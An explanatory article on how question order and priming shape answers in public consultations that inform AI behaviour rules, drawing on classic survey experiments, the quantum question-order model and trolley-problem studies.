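# Order and priming effects in surveys and public consultations on AI values

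## What collective input on AI values is, and what an order effect is

Order and priming effects are changes in people's answers caused by the questions, examples or instructions they saw earlier in the same survey or consultation. Survey researchers have documented these effects for decades, mostly in polls on politics and social issues. They now matter for AI too, because some AI developers and civic organisations ask members of the public how AI systems should behave and use the answers to write or revise the rules that models follow. "Collective input" means the judgements gathered from many members of the public for this purpose.

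### Why developers ask the public

Somebody has to decide how a chatbot should respond when a user asks which party to vote for, or whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Mostly the developer's own staff have decided. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an account of a public consultation on rules for a chatbot, says that employees had chosen the principles behind the company's Claude models, and that the company wanted to see what principles outsiders would choose. Its partner, a civic organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, had a broader reason for taking part. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the public should have a say in how AI behaves because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

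OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects the idea that a clever enough model would work out the right behaviour for itself, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and many cases have no answer on which everyone could agree. The lack of an agreed answer also makes order effects hard to assess. If a poll on a factual matter gives different results in different orders, researchers can look up the fact and see which order came closer, but they have no such check for a question about how an AI system ought to behave.

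### What becomes of the answers

Anthropic turned the answers into a constitution, a list of written principles for use in training. A grader model compares two possible responses to each of many prompts and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those decisions guide the model's training. OpenAI maintains a longer document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and behave safely. Public input influences that document less directly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how researchers turned the judgements of about 1,000 people into proposed changes. After internal review, the company adopted some of these and deferred or set aside others.

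Answers can also become a rubric, a list of written criteria (rubric items) for what an AI response should do or avoid. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used participants' ratings and suggestions to compile rubrics for 986 prompts, then used the rubrics to measure how closely several OpenAI models' responses matched participants' views.

Finally, answers can serve as training data. *PLURAL* (2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey, which holds responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, to seed synthetic data meant to teach models a range of cultural values. Any effect that question order had on the original answers carries over into the dataset.

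An experiment on a related kind of data supports this worry. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 paid annotators to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language called 54.4% of the tweets offensive. Those who did the offensive-language round first called 59.0% of the same tweets offensive, a gap well beyond chance. The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version, and the models' predictions differed too. Some of that disagreement would arise between any two groups of annotators, so order does not explain all of it. Labelling tweets is also different from telling a developer what values a model should have.

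### The course of a consultation

Most processes for collecting public input on AI values go through recruitment, screening, instructions, examples, the main tasks, follow-up questions and aggregation. A participant's context for a given question is everything the organisers have asked, shown or told them earlier in the process.

Context begins with the invitation. Naming AI as the subject lets people start thinking about it before they arrive. It also affects who takes part, since people with strong opinions on a topic are more inclined to sign up for a study of it.

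Screening questions then determine who may continue. Anthropic admitted only people who said that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news articles about it, because pilot participants without this background had submitted off-topic statements. But asking people what they have read also reminds them of it. *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation* (Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski, 2020) discusses the same difficulty in political science, where researchers sometimes want to know whether respondents have already encountered the information being tested. Asking beforehand can introduce the subject to people who had never encountered it, and asking afterwards can make people falsely remember having encountered it.

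Participants then receive instructions, which tell them what the exercise is for and often who is running it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the Anthropic consultation, reports that the instructions told participants that AI researchers wanted their system to behave in line with the public's values. A participant who wants to be agreeable could take this as a hint about which answers would be welcome.

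Many organisers also show examples. Where participants write statements for one another to vote on, the organisers usually add some of their own first, called seed statements. These help people understand the task and show what sorts of values the consultation is about. They can also affect what participants think of writing and how they judge what others write.

The main tasks may involve voting, ranking, rating or writing, usually many times, so each item becomes part of the context for the next. Someone ranking responses to a twentieth prompt has already ranked responses to nineteen others, and if they then rate criteria, the ranking is still fresh in their mind.

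Follow-up questions ask for reasons, further suggestions or personal details. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, warns in its guide *Writing Survey Questions* that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to bring up the ideas in those questions, so answers to an open question at the end ("what else should the AI do?") may still reflect the organisers' agenda. Questions about personal details such as ethnicity or income can lead people to answer later items as members of a group. For this reason, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, placed such questions near the end of their pilot survey on AI. Organisers who need the details to decide who is eligible cannot leave them until the end.

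Earlier influences on participants still affect the result at aggregation, after the participants have finished. Organisers merge similar statements, average ratings and often keep only the items above some threshold of support. A shift of a few points can then determine whether a principle enters the constitution, and the final list will not show that this happened.

### The terms, with one example

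Suppose a company surveys people about how its AI assistant should handle medical questions. It first asks how worried they are about AI systems giving false health information. It then asks, "When a user describes symptoms, should the assistant suggest a likely cause, or tell the user to see a doctor?" The invitation, the welcome screen and the worry question make up the context of the symptoms question.

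An order effect is a change in answers to a question caused by its position in the sequence or by what came before it. If 60% of people answer "see a doctor" to the symptoms question when it follows the worry question, but only 50% of comparable people do when it comes first, the order effect is 10 percentage points.

Priming is one way such a change can happen. It makes an idea, standard or feeling come to mind more easily, so that it influences a later answer. The worry question brings to mind a person harmed by bad advice, and the participant gives that person more weight a moment later. A question about waiting times for doctor's appointments might instead have brought to mind someone the assistant could help, and pushed the answers the other way. Order effects can also occur without priming, for example when a participant wants to sound consistent with an earlier answer.

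A response-order effect comes from the order of the options within a single question. For example, more people may choose "suggest a likely cause" when it is listed first. According to Pew Research Center, people who read a questionnaire tend to favour options near the top of a list, while people who hear it over the telephone tend to favour those near the end. The size of the effect varies a great deal. For questions that let people tick every option that applies, Pew Research Center (2019) cites one order effect of 15 points, compared with an average of 3 points across 21 surveys of its own panel.

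To find out whether this is happening, the company can run a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns participants to different versions of a survey. Half get the worry question first and half get the symptoms question first. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the order. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.1 points. A gap of 10 points is more than three times that and hard to attribute to chance, but a real effect of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The experiment also can't show what people "really" think without any context, because both versions provide one.

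Real polls show shifts as large as the one in this example, and in both directions. Researchers call the shift assimilation when a later answer moves towards what an earlier item brought to mind, and contrast when it moves away. In a Pew poll of October 2003, 45% of Americans favoured legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples when the question came right after one on same-sex marriage, and 37% when it did not. Pew classes this as contrast. In November 2008 the effect was assimilation, with 81% saying that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama if they had just answered the matching question about Democratic leaders, and 66% if they had not.

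### What order effects are not

Order is one of several things that can distort a survey. Tahaei and colleagues, who reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI, list the usual suspects:

- acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever one thinks of it;
- satisficing, or settling for an answer that will do instead of working out the best one;
- social desirability, where people give the answer that they expect others to approve of;
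- the order of questions and of answer options;
- framing, which includes the choice of words;
- sampling from a group that does not resemble the population.

These can occur together. For instance, a participant who is satisficing may choose the first acceptable option, which produces a response-order effect. The distinction still matters to anyone trying to fix a consultation.

A wording effect comes from how a question is phrased. In a January 2003 Pew poll, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did in a group whose question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. In a pure order effect the wording stays the same, so comparing two questionnaires item by item won't reveal the problem.

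Fatigue is harder to separate because it also depends on a question's position. People answer late questions more carelessly, whatever the early ones were about. In the tweet experiment, models did worse at predicting offensive-language labels when annotators had supplied those labels in their second round, and Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness as a possible reason. Researchers can distinguish fatigue from the effect of earlier content by replacing the earlier questions with equally long ones on an unrelated subject. If the shift remains, length probably caused it and a shorter questionnaire should help, but if it disappears, the content of the earlier questions caused it.

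Unrepresentative sampling concerns who answers. The common remedy is demographic weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches a population on traits such as age and country. Weighting does not correct an order effect that everyone in the sample shares. If a perfectly representative sample of a thousand people all answer the worry question first, their responses will give a good estimate of what the whole population would say after answering that question first.

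### Why questions about AI values are likely to be sensitive

Kern and colleagues note that survey researchers have found wording and order affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones. Questions about how AI should behave are opinion questions, and are rather susceptible to these effects.

Many questions about AI values are new to the people who have to answer them. In the six-country pilot that Tahaei and colleagues ran in 2023, all 282 participants had heard of AI, but 60% did not feel confident explaining it to an expert. That is a demanding test, and people have had three more years of chatbots since. Still, someone can use an assistant every day without ever having asked whether it should volunteer moral objections. Such a person has no stored opinion to report and has to form one on the spot, which psychologists call a constructed preference, from whatever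 is already in mind, including the previous question.

The questions are also abstract. Nearly everyone wants an assistant to be "helpful and safe", but OpenAI describes the meaning of that phrase as extremely dependent on context. Two participants may both endorse "safe" but mean different behaviour by it if one has just read about a teenager in distress and the other about a nurse checking a dose.

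Hitzig and colleagues name trade-offs between neutrality and guidance, empathy and directness, and caution and helpfulness. If a question mentions only one side of a trade-off, participants have to think of the other themselves, and an earlier item can determine whether they do. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its 2025 study, where participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

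All this is a reason to expect order effects in AI consultations, but it is far from proof that they occurred in any particular one. In general polling, order and priming sometimes have little effect. In the 2003 poll, question position did not significantly change answers on same-sex marriage, although it did change answers on legal agreements. And when Pew Research Center told half of a sample about the growing population gap between large and small American states before asking whether each state should keep two senators, opinion moved only slightly. Some views about AI may be just as settled. Most people would probably give the same answer about whether an assistant should produce racist abuse on request, wherever the question appeared. Position may or may not affect answers to the symptoms question, and only a split-ballot experiment on the consultation's own questions could show whether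 it does.

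## How an earlier question changes a later answer

None of the classic experiments on order effects asked about AI. They dealt with subjects such as abortion, inflation and the honesty of politicians.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering an opinion question into four steps. People interpret the question, retrieve some relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combine these into a judgement, and choose a response to report it. An earlier question can affect any of these steps, and at each step it can produce either assimilation or contrast, which Tourangeau and Rasinski call "carryover" and "backfire".

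### What can happen at each step

Tourangeau and Rasinski asked respondents whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, a real bill before the US Congress that very few people had heard of, and varied the questions that came before. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill and 55% said they didn't know. After unrelated questions, 12.5% favoured it and 62.5% didn't know. People who had just answered the inflation questions seem to have concluded that the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire, support was only 8.8%, so people apparently made the connection only when the questions were asked together. In a further experiment on a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was.

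An unexplained phrase such as "respect user autonomy" could leave participants in an AI consultation just as dependent on the preceding questions.

People answering a survey do not recall everything they believe about a subject, and the beliefs that come to mind most easily have a disproportionate influence on their answers. An earlier question can prime certain beliefs, making them easier to recall, and this effect can spread to related ideas. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that people who had answered four questions on women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four on traditional values, with a neutral group in between. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the difference, because abortion was a familiar issue and the wording was plain. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that such an effect depends on people with mixed views. Committed supporters of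 legal abortion will think of supporting arguments anyway, and committed opponents have no such arguments to prime.

People sometimes notice an influence on their answers and try to discount it. In an experiment by Schwarz and Clore, which Tourangeau and Rasinski describe, people's mood at the time affected how satisfied they said they were with life. This effect disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, apparently because people realised that the weather had caused their mood. People can also discount too much, as when they became less supportive of welfare spending after a block of questions about the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads.

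At the judgement step, an earlier item can supply a standard of comparison. Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger asked people to recall either good or bad events from their past and then rate their present lives. Those who recalled good events rated themselves less happy than those who recalled bad ones, presumably because the present seemed worse by comparison. The result reversed when people recalled the events vividly and in detail, apparently because the memories changed their mood instead of serving as a standard.

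An earlier item can also change how much weight people give to one aspect of a complicated subject. Iyengar and colleagues showed people about 40 minutes of television news, with more or less coverage of the energy crisis. People who saw more of these stories gave President Carter overall ratings that more closely matched their ratings of his energy policy. Similarly, someone who has just answered five questions about misinformation might judge an AI response mainly on its accuracy and hardly notice its tone.

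After people reach a judgement, they still have to fit it to the available options and decide whether they are willing to give that answer. Many want to appear consistent. If a participant has just agreed that an assistant should never deceive users, it is awkward to say a minute later that the assistant may tell a comforting lie to a dying patient. The pressure to be consistent is strongest when the questions are obviously linked and people care about the issue. People who care less may instead try to look moderate. Someone with mildly liberal views on abortion who has given several liberal answers in a row may welcome a chance to give a conservative one, to avoid seeming extreme.

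Tourangeau and Rasinski point to evidence that people who change their answers to make them consistent sometimes keep the new view for a long time, so not every change of this kind is superficial. Moral philosophers and psychologists have separately studied whether the first answer or the revised one is the better guide to what someone values.

### General questions and specific ones

Part-whole effects occur when a survey asks both a general question and a specific one that falls within it. In a well-known case, fewer people described themselves as "very happy" overall if they had just rated their marriage. Norman Bradburn suggested that they took the general question to be about the rest of their life because they had already reported on their marriage. Most had rated their marriage highly, so leaving it out lowered their rating of their overall happiness. Leaving out something bad should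 have the opposite effect, and Kalton, Collins and Brook found that people judged driving standards in general less harshly after rating young drivers.

Answers to a general question can also move towards answers to a specific question asked just before it. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of people who had not. Those asked about Bush first seem to have kept him in mind when they judged the country, rather than setting him aside as a topic they had already covered.

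If organisers ask whether an AI response was accurate and then whether it was good overall, some participants may leave accuracy out of their overall judgement because they have already rated it, while others may think about little else. With a longer list of specific questions, people are probably less likely to leave out what they have already rated, because they take the general question as a request to sum up. Tourangeau and Rasinski offer this as one possible reason why the marriage effect does not always replicate.

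The best-studied case concerns abortion. In a 1979 experiment by Schuman and Presser, 60.7% of Americans said that a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. Only 48.1% agreed when they were first asked about abortion in cases where the baby had a strong chance of a serious defect. The order barely affected support for abortion in the case of a defect, which was 84% when that question came first and 83% when it came second.

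There are two main explanations. According to the subtraction account, people who have already considered birth defects assume that the married woman must have some other reason. According to the contrast account, her reason looks weaker beside a much stronger one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Both accounts require people to find a birth defect the more compelling reason. Stark, Silber and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment between 2013 and 2015 in 14 samples from 12 countries (*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 2018).

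The effect appeared almost everywhere, including in places where both explanations rule it out. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes supported abortion equally for the birth defect and for the married woman when each question came first, yet asking about the birth defect first lowered support for the married woman's abortion by 9.9 points in Denmark, 10.7 in Norway and 3.4 in Sweden. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber had already found evidence against the subtraction explanation in 1985, when they asked people the reasons for their answer about the married woman and nobody mentioned birth defects. The abortion effect is one of the most reliable in survey research, but nobody has a satisfactory explanation for it.

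### Treating both sides alike

Researchers understand much better how the norm of even-handedness affects answers. In 1948 Hyman and Sheatsley's interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, and 37% said yes. The interviewers first asked another group whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in, and 73% of that group then said yes to Communist reporters. Apparently, many people who had just said that American reporters should be let in felt it would be unfair to refuse Communist ones.

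When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment decades later, the effect was smaller but still large. Roughly half of respondents said they would admit Communist reporters when asked that question first, and nearly three quarters said so when asked it second.

Stark and colleagues argue that an effect like this requires three conditions: people accept the norm, they favour one party over the other, and they don't think of the norm until they reach the second question. The researchers checked the second condition with a pair of questions from a 1947 Gallup poll about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In the original poll, people favoured the unions. Support for spending by businesses rose from 13% when that question came first to 24% when it came second, while support for spending by unions fell from 23% to 16%.

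In the 2014 American sample, people still favoured unions, and support for business spending rose from 37% to 43% when the union question came first. In Denmark and Taiwan, people favoured businesses, and support for union spending rose when the business question came first, from 33% to 38% in Denmark and from 10% to 15% in Taiwan. In the four samples where people felt much the same about unions and businesses, order made no significant difference. Iceland was the one clear exception, since Icelanders favoured businesses but were no more willing to let unions spend money after answering the business question.

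This is an unusually good record for a theory of order effects, because the theory predicted both where the effect would appear and its direction. The theory also implies that a consultation on AI risks an order effect wherever it asks about two rival groups in turn. For example, participants who have just said that an assistant should help write campaign material for the party they vote for may well answer differently about a party they dislike than if they had been asked about that party first.

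### What predicts the direction

Tourangeau and Rasinski identify several conditions that make one direction more likely than the other:

- If the issue is unfamiliar and the wording vague, answers tend to move towards the earlier items, provided that those items come immediately before.
- If the issue is familiar, assimilation is more likely when the earlier items are inconspicuous. An obvious block of them can make people suspicious, and they may discount what it brought to mind.
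- Extreme comparisons, and comparisons with something that seems different in kind, usually produce contrast. Moderate ones usually produce assimilation.
- A close logical connection between questions encourages consistency in people who care about the issue and a show of moderation in people who don't.

These are only tendencies, and they can conflict. The Journalist's Resource, a website for reporters, describes a 2014 survey analysed by the political psychologist David Wilson, in which 86% of Americans agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child. Among people who had first answered a question about a man hitting a woman, only 70% agreed. Wilson's explanation is that the earlier question drew attention to what the two acts have in common. That is plausible, but one could also have predicted contrast, with spanking looking mild beside what is surely a more extreme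 act. It would have been hard to know beforehand whether people would notice the similarity or the difference.

An earlier question is more likely to change the answers of people with mixed feelings than those of people whose beliefs all favor one side. People who know and care a lot about an issue are probably less affected than others.

Getting people to think harder does not reliably reduce the effect of an earlier question. If that question has brought one set of considerations to mind, further thought may just produce more of the same kind. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect this to stop once people have considered all their relevant beliefs, but few survey respondents get that far. Some order effects, but not all, are smaller on self-completed questionnaires than over the telephone, perhaps because people can take their time.

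### Clinton, Gore and the QQ equality

In September 1997 Gallup asked about a thousand Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports the results, taken from a 2002 review by Moore. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second. People thought of the two men as similar, so each man's rating moved towards the other's.

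Wang and Busemeyer also looked at how people's answers to the two questions were related. This table covers only people who answered yes or no to both.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Neither honest | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Opposite answers (the two rows above added together) | 22.14% | 22.46% |

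Putting Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by nearly 8. The share who gave opposite answers hardly changed. According to the "QQ equality" (QQ stands for "quantum question"), that share is always the same in both orders. For any two yes-no questions A and B,

p(yes to A, then no to B) + p(no to A, then yes to B) = p(yes to B, then no to A) + p(no to B, then yes to A).

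For Clinton and Gore, the left side is 0.0447 + 0.1767 = 0.2214 and the right side is 0.1991 + 0.0255 = 0.2246. The standard error of the difference is about 0.028, so this poll could not have ruled out a gap of five percentage points, and the close match may be partly luck. *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments* (2014) provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 people, and found strong support for it.

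Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum physics. They represent a person's opinion as an arrow of length one, and each answer as a direction (or a set of directions) in which the arrow could point. The closer the arrow is to an answer's direction or directions, the more likely the person is to give that answer. Giving an answer moves the arrow into line with it, and the response to the next question depends on this new position, which is why order matters.

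In the proof, A is the operation that projects the arrow onto "yes" to question A, and B is the same operation for question B. Angle brackets denote a quantity calculated from the person's starting arrow. The probability of "yes to A, then no to B" is then ⟨A − ABA⟩, and the probability of "no to A, then yes to B" is ⟨B − AB − BA + ABA⟩. Their sum is ⟨A + B − AB − BA⟩, which stays the same if A and B are swapped.

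Simpler behaviour can produce the same result. Suppose that some people, if asked each question on its own, would trust only one of the two men, and that a third of them change their second answer to match their first. The share who still give opposite answers is then the same in either order. Most of these people trust only Gore, so most of those who change end up trusting both men when the Gore question comes first and neither when the Clinton question comes first. That is the pattern in the table, and a third gives roughly the right numbers. Wang and Busemeyer are right that conventional probability models do not generally imply the equality, but some special cases do. Evidence for the equality is therefore not conclusive evidence for the quantum model.

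Pressure for consistency and even-handedness can each leave the share of people who give opposite answers to the two questions equal in both orders, provided the effect is equally strong in each order. Contrast can also fit this equality. In a 1995 Gallup poll on the honesty of the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between them widened from 21 points when each was asked about first to 31 when each was asked about second. The share of opposite answers was still nearly the same, at 40.3% in one order and 40.6% in the other.

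The equality does not hold when the survey gives people new information between the questions. In 1999 Gallup asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame, and introduced each question with a reminder of what the player had done. The share of respondents who said yes for one player and no for the other was 34.2% when the Rose question came first and 19.1% when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer say their model should fail here, because it assumes that only answering the first question changes a person's state of mind before the second. Many AI consultations explain each new topic before asking about it, which would violate the same assumption.

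One-way effects such as the one on abortion do not fit either, as some of Stark and colleagues' own figures show. In a German sample of about 4,200 people, when the birth-defect question came first, 89.4% accepted abortion for that reason and 56.9% accepted it for a married woman who wanted no more children. At least 32.5% must therefore have accepted abortion in one case and rejected it in the other. When the question about the married woman came first, 77.7% accepted abortion for her and 90.1% accepted it for a birth defect. The share giving opposite answers could have reached 32.2% in that order, but only if everyone who rejected abortion for a birth defect accepted it for the married woman, so it was almost certainly much lower.

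The theory behind the equality is also disputed. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that standard quantum models cannot account both for order effects and for people's tendency to give the same answer when a question is repeated. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, responded with an experiment in which 325 people answered one question, then another, and then the first again. They report that the results supported the quantum prediction that the question in between would make the repeated answer less certain. This dispute does not affect the finding that the equality held in the 70 surveys. However, the equality applies only to yes-no questions, and many AI consultations ask for ratings. Ratings required new models, which *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* develops.

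### How large and how general the effects are

The best-known experiments are famous partly because their effects were so large, so the shift between an ordinary pair of neighbouring questions is probably smaller. The size also varies considerably when researchers repeat the same experiment. In Stark and colleagues' data, asking about birth defects first lowered support for the married woman's abortion by 20.8 points in one German sample and by 5.5 points in one of the two American samples, where the drop was not quite statistically significant. Support did not change significantly in Japan. Education made no consistent difference to either effect they studied, so recruiting well-educated participants offers little protection.

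Question order changed how many people said yes, but it hardly changed which countries had the highest shares of yes answers. Stark and colleagues correlated the samples' results for each question when it came first with their results when it came second, and the correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. This is reassuring for comparisons among countries that all answered in the same order, but it doesn't help when one country answered in one order and another in the reverse.

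Other studies have found no order effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, one about Germany and the other about Europe. The order had no detectable influence on the answers, even though related questions about a smaller and a larger community seem like good candidates for an order effect. An experiment of that size could miss a shift of a few points, though probably not one as large as those in the classic experiments.

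An order effect does not necessarily make people's answers less stable. Jenke and King (2026), in the supplementary appendix to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report an experiment in which 1,037 people chose between two hypothetical political candidates and later faced the same choice again. Some first received a prime about age, personal qualities, race or gender. On the first choice, the age prime shifted the share choosing one of the candidates by 11.3 percentage points. On the second, after people saw the primes again, the age prime had almost no effect, but the gender prime shifted the share by 10.8 points. None of the primes significantly changed how often people switched candidates between the two choices.

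The evidence for the shifts is modest. Jenke and King made eight comparisons, and neither of the two clearest results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But if the general finding is right, organisers can't detect priming by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers, because the answers can match even when an earlier item has influenced both.

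Researchers have a much better estimate of the typical size of response-order effects. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments that reversed the order of two options in Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first option had one in only 1.8%.

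The advantage was larger for questions that were hard to understand, for options that were full sentences, and for questions that came later in the interview. It averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those with at least some college education. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the advantage to satisficing. Listeners have little time to think about the first option before the interviewer reads the second, so they are considering the second when they have to answer, and some settle for it. People reading a web page don't have that time limit, so 2.19 points is only a rough guide to the size of the effect in an online consultation. The direction may well be the opposite, as Pew's guidance on written questionnaires suggests.

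From the 1990s onwards, psychologists reported that subtle cues could change people's behaviour without their knowledge. In the best-known experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Other laboratories later failed to reproduce this and several similar findings. Priming has a poor reputation as a result, though these failures have little to do with surveys.

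Those failures are no reason to dismiss question-order effects. The walking experiment was supposed to show that a few words could influence an apparently unrelated action, whereas in a typical question-order experiment people answer two closely related questions seconds apart. The samples are often large and nationally representative, and several of the results have held up for decades. Stark and colleagues reproduced the 1947 finding on campaign spending 67 years later, in an online survey of Americans. The failed replications do cast doubt on weaker claims about consultations, for instance that a picture or a single word on a welcome screen will change what people think an AI system should do.

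## Order effects in moral judgement, and when a changed answer is an error

Many questions about how AI should behave are moral ones, and moral psychologists have run experiments on order effects. Most of these experiments used the trolley problem, a family of stories that philosophers invented to probe intuitions about killing. In the version called Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both actions kill one person and save five.

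### One case moves and the other hardly does

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people three sets of dilemmas, each in two orders. They concluded that order mattered in the set that contained only trolley cases and had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the figures one dilemma at a time. In one of the sets that had seemed unaffected, people rated the Switch dilemma at 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when it came first, but 1.5 when it followed two stories about killing a healthy person to save five patients. Order barely changed the ratings of those two stories.

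Across the three sets, order shifted only the ratings of actions that people tended to accept, and those ratings fell after a case that people liked less. The reanalysis of the eleven dilemmas was done after the fact, and the result for Switch in the medical set was only just statistically significant, so it would be weak evidence alone. But other researchers have found the same pattern. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first, and 78% did when it followed Push. For pushing the man, 46% accepted it in one order and 48% in the other.

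Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, tested 336 people, most of them students at Berkeley. A third of them read both Switch and Push before rating either. On a six-point scale of permissibility, Switch averaged 4.59 for those who had read it first and 3.80 for those who had read Push first. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

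In the same study, participants also answered six questions about their general moral commitments, such as whether lying is never permissible or is permissible when it does more good than harm. Some answered these before the dilemmas and others afterwards, but the order made no difference to either set of answers. An unrelated task separated the two sets, which may have kept one from influencing the other, much as scattering the inflation questions did in Tourangeau and Rasinski's survey.

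Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. They placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch so that each story differed only slightly from the one before. Half the participants went from Push to Switch and half from Switch to Push. On a scale from 1 to 6, Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, while Push averaged 2.16 in both positions. Seventeen of the 25 people who began with Switch agreed with diverting the trolley, compared with eight of the 25 who ended with it.

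As a baseline, a separate group of 100 students had each judged a single dilemma. Ratings stayed close to this baseline when the sequence began with Switch, but mostly fell well below it when the sequence began with Push. Judging Push first therefore lowered the ratings of Switch, but judging Switch first did not raise the ratings of Push. This is assimilation, as described in the previous section, in one direction only.

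Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who refuses to push the man may settle on a rule such as "never kill an innocent person", which also counts against pulling the switch. Someone who first approves of pulling the switch has no such rule to apply. Another possibility is that Push provokes a strong emotion, which keeps the judgement of Push stable and influences later judgements. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

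If the pattern holds for AI, organisers should watch for questions about things that nearly everyone finds repellent. Asking about helping a man to track his former partner's phone might lower support for helping a parent to monitor a young child's phone if that question comes next, even though answers about the former partner would be the same wherever the question appeared. Nobody has shown this effect for AI questions, and it may not carry over from the trolley cases, which are unusually vivid.

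### Philosophers are no steadier

One might expect people who think about moral dilemmas for a living to resist such effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports how many in each group gave Switch and Push the same moral rating:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
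|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The differences between groups in the size of the shift could easily be due to chance. Order also affected judgements about moral luck (whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree) and about harming someone versus failing to help.

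Critics replied that the philosophers might have answered hastily or been unfamiliar with the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore ran a larger study with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, the bystander uses a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor onto the track.

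Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Drop shifted by 0.31 standard deviations and Push by 0.18, both towards a milder judgement after Switch. The influence therefore runs both ways, though it is much stronger on Switch than on Drop or Push. A sample of 50 had suggested that it ran only one way.

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to give both cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54%). But the effect of order was no smaller. Nor was it smaller among philosophers, in a study large enough to have detected even a small difference. Among the 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch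 came first and 56% when it came second. That shift was larger than among other philosophers, but not significantly. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that expertise does not protect people from these effects.

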